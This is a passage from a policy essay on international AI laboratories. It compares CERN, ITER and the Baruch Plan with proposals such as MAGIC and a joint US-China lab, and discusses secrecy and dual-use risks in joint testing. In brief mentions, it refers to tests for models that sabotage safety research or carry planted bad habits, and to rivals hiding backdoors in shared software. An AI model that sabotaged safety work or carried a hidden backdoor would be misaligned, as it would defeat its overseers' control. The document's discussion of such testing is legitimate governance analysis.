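Every member wants its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so several of them make the same part. Europe and South Korea both build sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber where fusion will take place, and Russia and China make the same kind of magnet coil. Akko Maas, an ITER official whom Åberg quotes, says any safety expert would want a single manufacturer for the vessel because it is the first safety barrier.

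A country earns a fixed credit for each part it supplies to ITER, whatever the part costs to make, according to *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) from Fusion for Energy, the agency that supplies Europe's share. A country that agrees to make a magnet worth 100 credits earns 100 whether it spends the equivalent of 80 or 200. Each country bears its own overruns, and most of its money goes to its own companies.

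The US Congress might not have agreed to join ITER under any arrangement other than contributions in kind, in which members supply parts instead of money. The 2005 law that authorised American participation required that the United States make at least a proportionate share of the high-technology parts, pay for no other member's cost overruns and have full access to the data. Contributions in kind satisfied the first two conditions almost automatically.

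### Why the same arrangement caused delay

Fixed credits protect members from one another's extra costs but not from one another's delays. If seven members each had an independent 90 percent chance of delivering on time, the chance of all seven doing so would be only 48 percent. The central organisation can't easily reassign a late part to another supplier, because making that part is the member's contribution.

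Parts from different factories also have to fit together. In 2022 engineers lowered the first of the ITER vessel's nine sections into the reactor pit. They lifted it out the next year because they had found cracks in cooling pipes and errors in the shape of the vessel's edges.

The talk *ITER--Is it a model For International Scientific Cooperation?* argued that a project like ITER needs a complete design, an experienced organisation and someone in charge, and that it had lacked many of these. The director-general was in theory responsible for everything, but the seven national agencies controlled nearly all the hardware. According to *Turmoil at ITER continues* in Physics Today, a management review called ITER's leadership weak and found that the central staff did not see their own success as depending on the success of the agencies.

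ITER's leaders knew they were accepting a bad way to manage construction. G.S. Lee, a deputy director-general, told Åberg that neither option was very good, "but the worst is not doing it."

Contributions in kind were only one cause of ITER's delay. In a presentation on the new schedule, Becoulet also listed Covid, problems with the regulator and unrealistic plans. Large fusion projects with a single owner can run late too. The National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory, opened about five years late and cost several times its budget.

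### ITER's record on cost and schedule

When the members signed the ITER treaty, they expected to spend €5 billion over ten years and start operating in 2016, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*. The American Institute of Physics reported that the estimate for the American share alone rose from $1.1 billion in 2005 to $3.9 billion in 2014. The Congressional Research Service calculates that revisions in 2016 and 2024 each added $5.2 billion to an original total of $10 billion.

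ITER's latest plan, Baseline 2024, sets the start of research for 2034. In 2039, four years later than the 2016 plan promised, the reactor should begin using deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen it needs to reach its main goal. The 2016 plan also promised a first test in 2025. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* points out that the 2025 and 2034 starting dates are not directly comparable, because the earlier plan began with a brief test at 100,000 amperes and the new one begins with research at up to 15 million.

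The European Court of Auditors puts the start of research at 2035 and reports that the new plan raised the cost of Europe's share from €21.6 billion to €25.8 billion in 2024 prices. Europe's new figure is higher than the American figure for the entire project. The true total is hard to work out because the fixed credits record the value members agreed for each component, however much they later spent on it.

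The auditors also report that the project would now end in 2059. The treaty expires in 2042, and the members can extend it by at most ten years. To finish the programme, they would have to amend the treaty, and every member would have to approve the amendment at home.

ITER has done better recently. The ITER Organization (2025) reported that work in 2024 and 2025 was somewhat ahead of the new schedule and under the planned cost. *In pictures* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that engineers installed the sixth of the reactor's nine sections in July 2026, almost six months early. Barabaschi (2025), ITER's director-general, attributes the improvement to a reorganisation, changes to major contracts and a better relationship with the regulator. These results suggest that a shared laboratory can recover from bad management, although a schedule written in 2024 is easier to keep than one written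 in 2006.

Private companies may answer the question ITER was built to answer before ITER does. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 45 companies working on commercial fusion, and in an industry survey 89 percent of them expected fusion to supply electricity by the end of the 2030s. These companies have an incentive to be optimistic because they need investors. But if they are even roughly right, competing companies will have an answer at about the same time as ITER. A joint AI experiment would have far less time before its rivals overtook it.

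### What happened to Russia's role after 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine affected the two laboratories differently. Russia was never a member of CERN but took part under a cooperation agreement. CERN's council let that agreement lapse on 30 November 2024, so several hundred scientists at Russian institutes could no longer participate. CERN kept its ties with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow.

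Russia remains a full member of ITER, despite European sanctions. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the EU's dilemma over relying on Russian expertise and technology. The ITER treaty lets a member withdraw after ten years but has no procedure for expelling one. If Russia had been removed, the other members would also have had to replace its parts. In June 2026 all seven members resolved to continue working together, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026).

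Contributions in kind thus made ITER slow to build but hard to break up. A shared AI laboratory might gain similar protection if each member supplied something the others needed, but any member could then stop the work by withholding its contribution. The stakes would also be higher, because AI research could have military uses. European governments can tolerate Russian engineers at ITER partly because what they learn there is unlikely to matter in the war in Ukraine.

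### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its officials knew that others would eventually build them. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired a committee on how to prevent an arms race. The committee relied on a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, shaped much of the panel's thinking.

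The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, divided atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. Under its plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make material for bombs, and only the authority would do research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do safe work, such as using radioactive materials in medicine.

The panel did not think inspection alone would be enough, because inspectors would have to judge the intentions of governments that had good reason to mislead them. If the authority alone could run uranium mines, inspectors who found a national mine would immediately know that the country had broken the rules. The authority would also do advanced research so that its inspectors knew what to look for. It would spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the plants on its own soil would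 alert the others without gaining a monopoly.

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

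The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs while the Soviet Union stayed closed. Whichever side moved first had to trust the other to follow, which is the commitment problem Fearon describes.

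The Soviet government also expected the authority to side with the United States, as most UN members did at the time. Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and Soviet scientists tested one in August 1949. American actions did not help the negotiations. In July 1946, soon after Baruch presented his plan, the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. On 1 August Truman signed a law that stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain.

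Some critics blame Baruch for turning an offer into an ultimatum. His changes probably made agreement less likely, but Stalin would have had strong reasons to refuse the original offer too, since it also put Soviet mines under foreign ownership.

A joint experiment could not have helped much in 1946, because the American and Soviet governments already knew that atomic bombs worked. Nobody yet knows how advanced AI will behave, and an alarming result would give governments a reason for restraint that Stalin never had with the atomic bomb.

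### Which features AI shares with each case

The table compares the three cases with AI on five points.

| | CERN | ITER | Baruch Plan | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term military value | Very low | Low | Decisive | High |
| Need for one expensive machine | Strong | Strong | None: each superpower could build its own plants | Strong for smaller countries, weak for the US and China |
| Openness of results | Duty to publish | Duty to publish, after time to protect inventions | Authority would control dangerous knowledge | Mixed: some open models, many secret methods |
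| Rivals among the members | Former enemies, by then on the same side | US, China and Russia | US and Soviet Union, had it succeeded | US and China, if the aim is to replace their race |
| Time from proposal to first result | About 9 years | About 49 years, on the current plan | No result | Must be short, since models change within months |

Three cases can't prove which of these points matters most, especially since they differ on several at once. But low military value probably explains much of the rest. It let CERN's members promise to publish and accept majority votes, and ITER's members teach one another to build reactors. In military value, AI is much more like the atomic bomb than like particle physics.

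Countries such as Canada and Germany have good reasons to pool their money in a shared AI laboratory. Like European states around 1950, they would struggle to pay for the largest projects alone and are losing researchers to richer laboratories abroad. The United States and China can each build the largest AI systems without help, just as both Cold War superpowers could build nuclear bombs, so sharing the cost gives them little reason to join. A laboratory that follows CERN closely may therefore attract many countries without including the United States and China, whose race it was supposed to replace.

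A joint AI laboratory would have more in common with ITER if its members wanted to answer a question about the technology's future. They could share the cost of the test and agree beforehand on what would count as success. They could also contribute in kind with less delay than at ITER, where a missing magnet holds up the whole machine, because one country's computing time can often replace another's. But ITER's members joined partly to learn how to build the reactor, whereas members of an AI laboratory might want to stop each other from learning how to build the most capable system.

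The Baruch Plan's failure is strong evidence against giving an international laboratory a monopoly on the most dangerous AI research. It is weaker evidence against a small laboratory that leaves national programmes alone, as ITER does. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to share ownership of atomic energy in 1946, but in 1988 they measured each other's nuclear explosions.

Even nine years would be too long for most questions about AI. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, only nine years ago, in 2017. The 1988 experiment took less than a year from the ministers' proposal to the first explosion, largely because both countries already had test sites, drilling rigs and trained staff. An AI laboratory could save similar time by starting in existing data centres instead of building its own.

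## Proposals for an international AI laboratory

"CERN for AI" is a popular name for an international AI laboratory, but the institutions it describes have little in common. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. In some, governments would ban everyone else from building advanced AI, while others would only give scientists more computing time.

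However good its research, a laboratory would help rivals settle trajectory questions together only if the United States and China could both see how it reached its results and believed them enough to act on them. Few of the proposals would achieve this, mostly because they leave out one or both countries.

### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

The most ambitious proposals would make the laboratory the only place in the world allowed to build the most capable models. Others, including the main European ones, would have it compete with companies to build frontier models.

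A safety laboratory would instead study models that companies supply. In a version Chatham House describes, it would arrange access to these models so that researchers could compare their safety. The least ambitious kind of laboratory would provide computing power to scientists who use AI in fields such as biology. The International Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* criticises earlier proposals for focusing narrowly on science and academia.

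People who propose an international AI laboratory often leave unclear whether it would be a near-monopoly or one more competitor. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, suggests in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that many countries and companies pool their resources in a single civilian project, which might have several sites. This project would be close to a monopoly if the companies closed their own programmes, but one more competitor if they kept them running. Brundage is not sure that this is the right plan but thinks it deserves serious consideration.

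Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has used CERN as a model for two different ideas. He once said the world would need a CERN for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can) to coordinate safety research. In January 2026 he described a larger hope, that the best researchers would take the last steps to AGI together in an international equivalent of CERN. Companies could keep competing while supporting the first idea, but the second makes little sense unless they stop competing.

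### An exclusive laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out the strictest proposal. Member states would sign a treaty making MAGIC the only legal developer of advanced AI. Everyone else could still build narrow systems, such as software that reads medical scans, but could not use more than about 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a model.

Members would enforce the limit through cloud-computing companies, which already track how much computing their customers use. Members would also refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed outside the treaty or broke it. The proposal includes no budget.

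The limit is one-twentieth of the 2 × 10^25 operations that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives for training GPT-4. The ban would therefore have ruled out training a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling when the proposal appeared.

Members would also have to keep lowering the limit, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge, because better training methods get more out of the same computing power. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After four years, a training run just under an unchanged limit would match a model that once took 1.6 × 10^25 operations to train, nearly as many as GPT-4 took. Each cut would bring more companies under the ban, including some doing work that nobody had considered dangerous before.

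The laboratory's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable models. If they failed, they would stop and wait for new evidence. The first products would be scientific results, such as new medicines, which all members would share.

An international laboratory would be a good way to find out whether safety methods still work as AI becomes more capable. Its researchers would test each step before taking the next, and no competitor could overtake them while they did. None of the other designs would allow as much time for testing.

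Few people would see the evidence MAGIC produced. It would keep its computers off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups, and make them sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison. Reviewers would vet research before it was shared, even with scientists from member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a few took part in the most advanced research. If 100 countries joined and 15 had scientists on the sensitive projects, the other 85 would have to take the results on trust, much as they now do with companies' results.

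That might be enough if American and Chinese scientists were both among the insiders. Even then, a single laboratory would lack the check that two separate teams provide at CERN's collider. Hausenloy and colleagues mention an alternative, a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. The laboratories could repeat one another's experiments, but the network would be harder for members to guard.

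### Why the ban has to come first

Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to the ban. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries, where most advanced AI development happens, might each ban it at home and then turn their national bans into a treaty.

A government that closes its leading AI companies must already think the danger is serious. In the earlier example of two governments, the one that put the risk of uncontrollable AI at only 2 percent would refuse to sign. An experiment might change its mind, but MAGIC could not run the experiment until the government had agreed to the ban.

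MAGIC therefore makes more sense as a result of a successful joint experiment than as a place to hold the first one. If a smaller test persuaded both governments that advanced AI was dangerous, they would have a reason to stop racing, and an exclusive laboratory would let them continue the research carefully.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has proposed a similar rule for a narrower set of systems. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, would let developers build very high-risk AI only inside an international joint laboratory. A narrower ban is easier to accept, but governments would still have to agree on which systems were that risky, and they need the experiments partly to find that out.

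*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) examines how such a laboratory might work and compares it with a national "AGI Manhattan Project". It bases the laboratory's operating rules partly on those of Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists study the most dangerous viruses without releasing them. An AI laboratory could similarly train a model and test whether anyone could control it, without putting it to use.

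Biosafety laboratories are a weaker guide to how rivals could come to believe the same result. Several countries run their own, and scientists in one country can often check a finding from another by working with the same virus. If the only copy of a dangerous AI model were kept in one international laboratory, outsiders could not repeat the work, so rivals would need their own staff present from the beginning.

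The CIGI design also covers what the laboratory should do if it discovers a threat to global security, which matters for a joint experiment too. Suppose the staff find that a new model can break into most banks, and the host government hears about it two days before the other members. They would probably never trust the host again. The members could avoid this by agreeing in advance that all of them would get the news at the same time.

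### Studying models that companies supply

A laboratory that only studied existing models would not need a ban. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes one called the AI Safety Project. It would have a large computing budget and a staff of leading researchers and engineers, and would get its models through agreements with AI companies. It would aim to do safety research on the scale of CERN or ITER, but companies and nonprofits could be members as well as governments.

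The main difficulty is getting access to companies' models. Researchers with deep access could copy a model's weights or learn how the company trained it, and even someone who only asks it questions can use the answers to train an imitation, so companies have good commercial reasons to refuse. Under a voluntary arrangement, they can also withhold a new model, as Anthropic did with the British institute.

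Ho and colleagues point out that different kinds of research need different kinds of access to a model. Testers can look for dangerous abilities by sending a model questions over the internet. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need its weights, but they may not need the newest model, which its owner guards most closely.

Older models could be enough for a useful joint experiment, such as the search for planted bad habits described earlier. Suppose American and Chinese companies each supplied three generations of models, with the newest a year old. The two governments would have the same data, though they would still have to guess how any trend had continued over the past year.

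Such an experiment would work only if China helped to design it. Because views of AI risk differ around the world, Ho and colleagues expect the American and British governments, AI companies and nonprofit groups to start the project and other countries to join later. By then the founders would have chosen the tests and decided how to interpret the results. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust those results, just as Soviet officials would have had little reason to trust the 1988 nuclear experiment if the Americans had written its rules alone.

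The project might also take safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence how new models are built. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers work for both. This would help the project keep up with the latest methods, though a researcher whose main employer was OpenAI might not seem neutral to a rival.

Ho and colleagues also describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy, commission or build advanced models for countries that lack them. They cite Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries, as one precedent. The Collaborative might, for example, pay a company to adapt its model to a language with too few speakers to make the work profitable.

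The Collaborative is mostly a way to distribute AI, so it would answer few trajectory questions. The United States and China already have advanced models and would have little need for its products. It might still help persuade other countries to accept rules on AI, since governments could offer access to its models only to countries that sign up. But a model powerful enough to be a worthwhile reward may also be dangerous to share.

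### European plans to build frontier models

In 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a CERN for AI. The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. The laboratory's mission would be to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and speed up useful applications of it.

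The founding members would be the EU countries, other countries in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Their representatives would make the major decisions, with votes weighted partly by how much each country paid, and leave daily work to the director. Less sensitive projects could take place at universities and companies across Europe. Projects with possible military uses, such as research on cyberattacks, would almost always stay with in-house teams and have very little outside contact.

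The plan would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, a figure first given in the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*. About €25 billion would go to data centres. The money would come mainly from the EU, member countries and companies, and the laboratory could earn more by licensing its models or renting out spare computers. It would spend at least a quarter of its resources on basic research, including studies of how models work internally.

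*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing power that cannot stay at the frontier alone. It argues that these countries must otherwise choose between depending on American or Chinese AI and falling behind without it. Members would pool computers, data and researchers, and share the right to use the resulting models.

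Neither project is likely to catch up. In October 2025, by the count Abecassis and colleagues use, the United States had AI computing power equal to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and China had 231,000. The other six G7 countries together had 79,000, about 7 percent of the American total. American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and the Centre for Future Generations' proposed budget is about 4 percent of that a year.

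Supporters reply that a well-chosen strategy can make up for some of the gap. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, whose models came fairly close to the frontier at lower cost. They also project that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, which a group of rich countries could afford. But a leading company makes many experimental runs for every successful model, and some forecasts they mention are several times higher.

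They are also optimistic about recruitment. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who grew up in Europe or India and now work for American companies. A partnership would therefore have many people to approach, but the count gives little evidence of how many would leave their current jobs.

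### Why a European laboratory would add a competitor

A European laboratory would not give the United States and China a shared answer even if it caught up, because neither country would be a member. Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to strengthen its members' economies, armed forces and bargaining power. These are reasonable goals for a middle-sized country, but the United States and China give the same reasons for racing, and they would probably see the laboratory as another rival.

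The laboratory's most important results might also be the hardest for outsiders to check. Petropoulos and colleagues propose releasing its first models openly. As models became more dangerous, the laboratory would license the weights only to approved companies, and later let customers use the models only on its own computers. This is a sensible safety rule, but the United States and China would see less of the models as they approached the level that worried both countries most.

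If the laboratory stayed a year behind the leading companies, it would test each new generation of AI for controllability about a year after those companies had built it. The results could still help other countries, but they would not give the leading companies a reason to wait.

There is still a case for a third project. Ho and colleagues think a capable neutral coalition might calm a race by making it less damaging to fall behind. A European institute might also develop tests that American and Chinese scientists could repeat on their own models. The Centre for Future Generations' plan would let universities from non-member countries join some projects, and its basic research would be fairly easy to publish. But Europe could do this work without spending €25 billion on data centres to build a competing model.

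### What the European Union has paid for

The EU has so far mainly funded computing power spread across many sites. Its AI Factories give start-ups and university researchers access to supercomputers. Petropoulos and colleagues report that each factory can spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for about 5,000 advanced Nvidia chips, at a time when OpenAI and other companies were building clusters of more than 100,000.

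Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 AI chips, was running by late 2025, and France was due to get another large machine, Alice Recoque, in 2026. The EU also planned five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues put the EU's commitments at over €20 billion, but much of this was for computers not yet built.

In November 2025 the Commission responded to the call for a CERN for AI by launching RAISE, a €107 million pilot programme that supports scientists who use AI. Its budget is less than half a percent of what the Centre for Future Generations asked for, and the programme has a different purpose.

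Five gigafactories would together have at least 500,000 chips, enough for frontier research if one project could use most of them. But the EU would have to decide to combine them, and each site will have its own investors and customers. Under present plans, European researchers will get much better computers, but Europe will have no single laboratory that could test the most capable models, let alone one that American and Chinese officials would trust.

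A new institution could start quickly. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can take both public and private money. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, is a Joint Undertaking and began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. But in 2023, five years later, it had only 36 staff because it struggled to recruit specialists.

### Laboratories with the leading powers inside

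An American-led project would have better models than a European one. Belfield proposes a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies. They would begin with a pilot project, raise their investment if it went well, and gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also focuses on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. It compares this coalition with a purely American government project, regulated private companies and a global project led by the United Nations.

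Allies in such a project would learn about the frontier firsthand, an advantage over a European laboratory that trails behind it. But China would be outside. If the allies announced that their newest model was uncontrollable, Chinese officials might suspect a trick to make China slow down, and if they announced that it was safe, the officials might conclude that they had to work faster. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the fifth and last phase, by which time the allies would have run their most important experiments without them.

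*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. This arrangement fits the purpose of a joint experiment much better, because both governments could send staff and check the results.

The main difficulty with an international AI laboratory is that it would have to be the best AI laboratory in the world. It would therefore need many of the chips and researchers that American and Chinese companies now use to compete. Both governments would also want to use whatever it built, which would make the laboratory a form of joint production. Each would worry that the other was benefiting more, for example by using what its engineers learned there in a military programme.

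A US-China laboratory that only tested models would be easier to start. Each government might fund 50 researchers, who could begin with open-weight models. The laboratory could not stop the race by itself, and its researchers would know less about the newest models than the companies' own staff. But it would give both governments the same evidence from the start, which none of the European or allied plans would do.

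The table compares the main designs on the points that matter most for a joint experiment.

| Design | Main work | Members | Source of frontier models | Would the US and China see and believe its answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Build advanced AI as the only legal developer | Treaty members, possibly led by the US and China | Builds them | Yes if both have staff inside, but a ban must come first |
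| CIGI's joint laboratory | Develop high-risk AI under strict containment | States that agree to close cooperation | Builds them | Yes if both take part from the beginning |
| AI Safety Project | Study how to make models safe | At first the US, the UK, companies and nonprofits | Companies supply them | Only if China helps to design the tests |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Spread access to AI | Governments and companies | Buys, commissions or builds them | It would answer few trajectory questions |
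| Centre for Future Generations' laboratory | Build trustworthy general-purpose AI | European countries and Canada | Builds them | They could check its published research, but not its most sensitive work |
| Bridge-power partnership | Build competitive frontier models | Middle-sized economies | Builds them | Probably not, since both are outside |
| US-led allied project | Combine the allies' frontier projects | The US and its allies | Builds them with companies | The US would, but China probably would not |
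| Joint US-China laboratory | Build the world's best AI | The US and China | Builds them | Yes, if each accepts the other's access |

### Whether a laboratory distracts from enforcement

Some supporters of strict AI regulation think an international laboratory is a distraction. They expect governments to choose the easiest version, a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies. They think that without a pause in AI development, it would stay well behind and do little for safety. In their view, a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies would do far more, but the companies would never agree to merge.

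Critics of the laboratory also think more research will not solve the main problem, which is that nobody can stop a company or country from building something dangerous. They want governments to agree first on red lines, limits that no developer may cross. An inspectorate would follow, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all called for some form of international oversight, so the critics see more momentum behind this plan than behind a laboratory.

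Defenders of a laboratory reply that governments can have both a laboratory and an inspectorate. The Future of Life Institute (2024) describes a plan in which an inspectorate would let countries import large numbers of AI chips only if they promised to use them safely and allowed checks. A shared laboratory would train the most advanced models, and the inspectorate would supervise their release. Belfield's proposal for an allied project also includes an inspectorate and controls on chips. Access to the laboratory's models could give countries another reason to accept inspection.

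Both sides cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Hausenloy and colleagues treat it as a precedent for MAGIC. The critics point out that governments signed a general agreement first and tightened the detailed controls later. The treaty probably supports the critics more, because governments banned the chemicals without building a shared laboratory to make replacements. But they did rely on shared science, including a panel of experts that studied the damage.

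The critics are right that a catch-up laboratory is a poor substitute for rules. Tens of billions of euros for a European competitor would pay for some safety research and a great deal of computing power, but the computing power would not restrain anyone else. Their objection is much weaker against a small laboratory that designs and runs tests. If a treaty prohibited models that their developers could not control, inspectors would need those tests to identify such models.

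Starting with red lines also has a milder form of MAGIC's problem. A government that thinks AI is safe has little reason to accept a strict limit, whoever enforces it. It might still accept a limit well above anything it plans to build in the next year or two. The two governments could run joint tests during that time, having agreed at signing that certain results would lower the limit.

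## Secrecy and dual use

The third premise of the argument for joint experiments is that rivals can run one without revealing their secrets. The confident government in the earlier example had so little to gain from a test that even a small leak could make it refuse. Even if both sides reveal the same amount, the leading country has more to lose, because its secrets are more useful to its rival than its rival's are to it.

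### What an experiment can leak

A shared test of an AI model can leak four things, and a safeguard that protects one may not protect the others.

The most obvious thing to keep secret is the model itself. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file that fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies it gets the product of a very expensive training run for almost nothing.

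The methods used to build the model are harder to guard because they take up little space. A better way of choosing training data might take one page to explain, and a visiting engineer could remember it.

A test can also produce dangerous knowledge. If testers ask a model to break into a bank's network and it succeeds, the record of the test contains a working attack. The questions can be as sensitive as the answers, because a government that writes good questions about nuclear weapons reveals which steps its scientists consider difficult.

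Finally, a rival may learn from the result where to invest. After the bombing of Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and hid most of what the model wrote while reasoning. Competitors could still see from the test scores that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its method. DeepSeek may well have been working on the idea already, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's scores helped.

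Technical safeguards cannot keep the result from the participants, because they run the experiment to learn it. They can only choose a question whose answer helps them all about equally. The trial of research speed described earlier is a poor choice by this standard. If it found a fourfold speed-up, both governments would learn of the danger of a feedback loop, but they would also have a reason to buy more AI for their researchers. Anthropic had a similar worry when it redacted much of METR's evidence.

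### How safety research can help a rival

AI safety research is often dual use, meaning it serves both safety and military or commercial advantage. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives three examples.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that get higher ratings. The same technique can teach a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Communist Party ideology, depending on who does the rating.

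Developers can also use a test to train a model. For example, a set of automatically scored hacking tasks measures how well a model attacks computers, but a developer can also reward the model for each success to make it better at hacking.

The third example is research on how models work internally. Its main purpose is to show whether a model is safe, but in a few cases its discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. Such designs most help developers with few chips, including Chinese companies that cannot freely buy American chips.

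One objection is that China's researchers are good enough to find most of these methods themselves, so secrecy only delays them. RAND accepts much of this but argues that a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if progress speeds up. The evidence of faster progress in 2026 has strengthened that argument since RAND published it.

### Which kinds of cooperation leak least

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, compares four kinds of joint work on four risks. Joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones, or help one rival more than the other. It might also expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as the weak points of a country's power grid, or give one side a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

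| Area of joint work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps one rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

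These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the differences between them are small. Bucknall and colleagues advise rivals to expect more difficulty with joint evaluations but do not advise against them.

Shared standards carry the least risk of exposing sensitive information because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. For example, two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident without showing each other their models. The main danger is political, since countries sometimes push for standards that favour their own companies.

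Verification methods check a claim that somebody has already made, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. The parties can limit the check to agreed facts, much as the members of the Open Skies Treaty limit what their cameras can record. A rival that helps design the method might hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

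Evaluations of weapons knowledge are less suited to joint experiments, partly because the testers need to know about weapons. Testers also use special techniques to get the best performance out of a model, so teaching a rival how to test a model properly can also teach it how to improve its own. For example, researchers found that models solved many more problems when told to think step by step, and developers later built that instruction into some of their products.

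This ranking is of limited help for joint experiments. Work on standards and verification methods leaks little because it produces few new findings, but a joint experiment is more like an evaluation.

Rivals can choose evaluations that don't require dangerous knowledge. Testing whether a model sabotages safety research or searching it for planted bad habits requires no knowledge of weapons, whereas testing whether it helps novices make a biological weapon requires a good deal. The safer tests also bear more directly on what the two governments most need to know, which is whether anyone can control advanced AI. But a thorough search for bad habits may require access to the model's weights, which puts the model and the methods at greater risk.

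### What happened when America shared its nuclear locks

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs of these locks with the Soviet Union because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch might have killed millions of Americans.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. In terms of the four leaks, the Soviet Union got no weapon and no bomb-making methods, and a better lock did not make its bombs more powerful.

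The United States was less willing to help China and Pakistan, although RAND thinks the circumstances tended to favour sharing. RAND attributes the difference partly to earlier contact, since American experts had dealt with their Soviet counterparts for years but had no such history with the Chinese or the Pakistanis. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch if it had better control over them, so the lock might have reduced the risk of an accident but increased the risk of nuclear war.

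That fear also applies to AI. A method that made AI systems more reliable could lead an army to use them where it would not have dared to before. The new systems might be safer than the old ones but still not safe enough for those uses.

The locks are good evidence that a country will sometimes give a safety method to an enemy. They are weaker evidence about joint experiments, because the Americans only had to explain an idea, not examine a Soviet bomb. The 1988 nuclear tests were closer to a joint experiment, since each side's instruments had to measure the other's bomb without revealing its design. In both cases the safety information was fairly easy to separate from the weapon. This separation is harder with AI, but engineers have proposed several ways to achieve it.

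### A neutral site with jointly bought equipment

The parties could run the test in a third country, such as Switzerland, on computers they bought together. Neither side would then have to let foreigners into its own data centres, where they might learn how many chips it has, how it connects them and how it protects them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar setup called a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides can physically guard. The paper proposes it for checking treaty compliance, but it would also suit a joint experiment.

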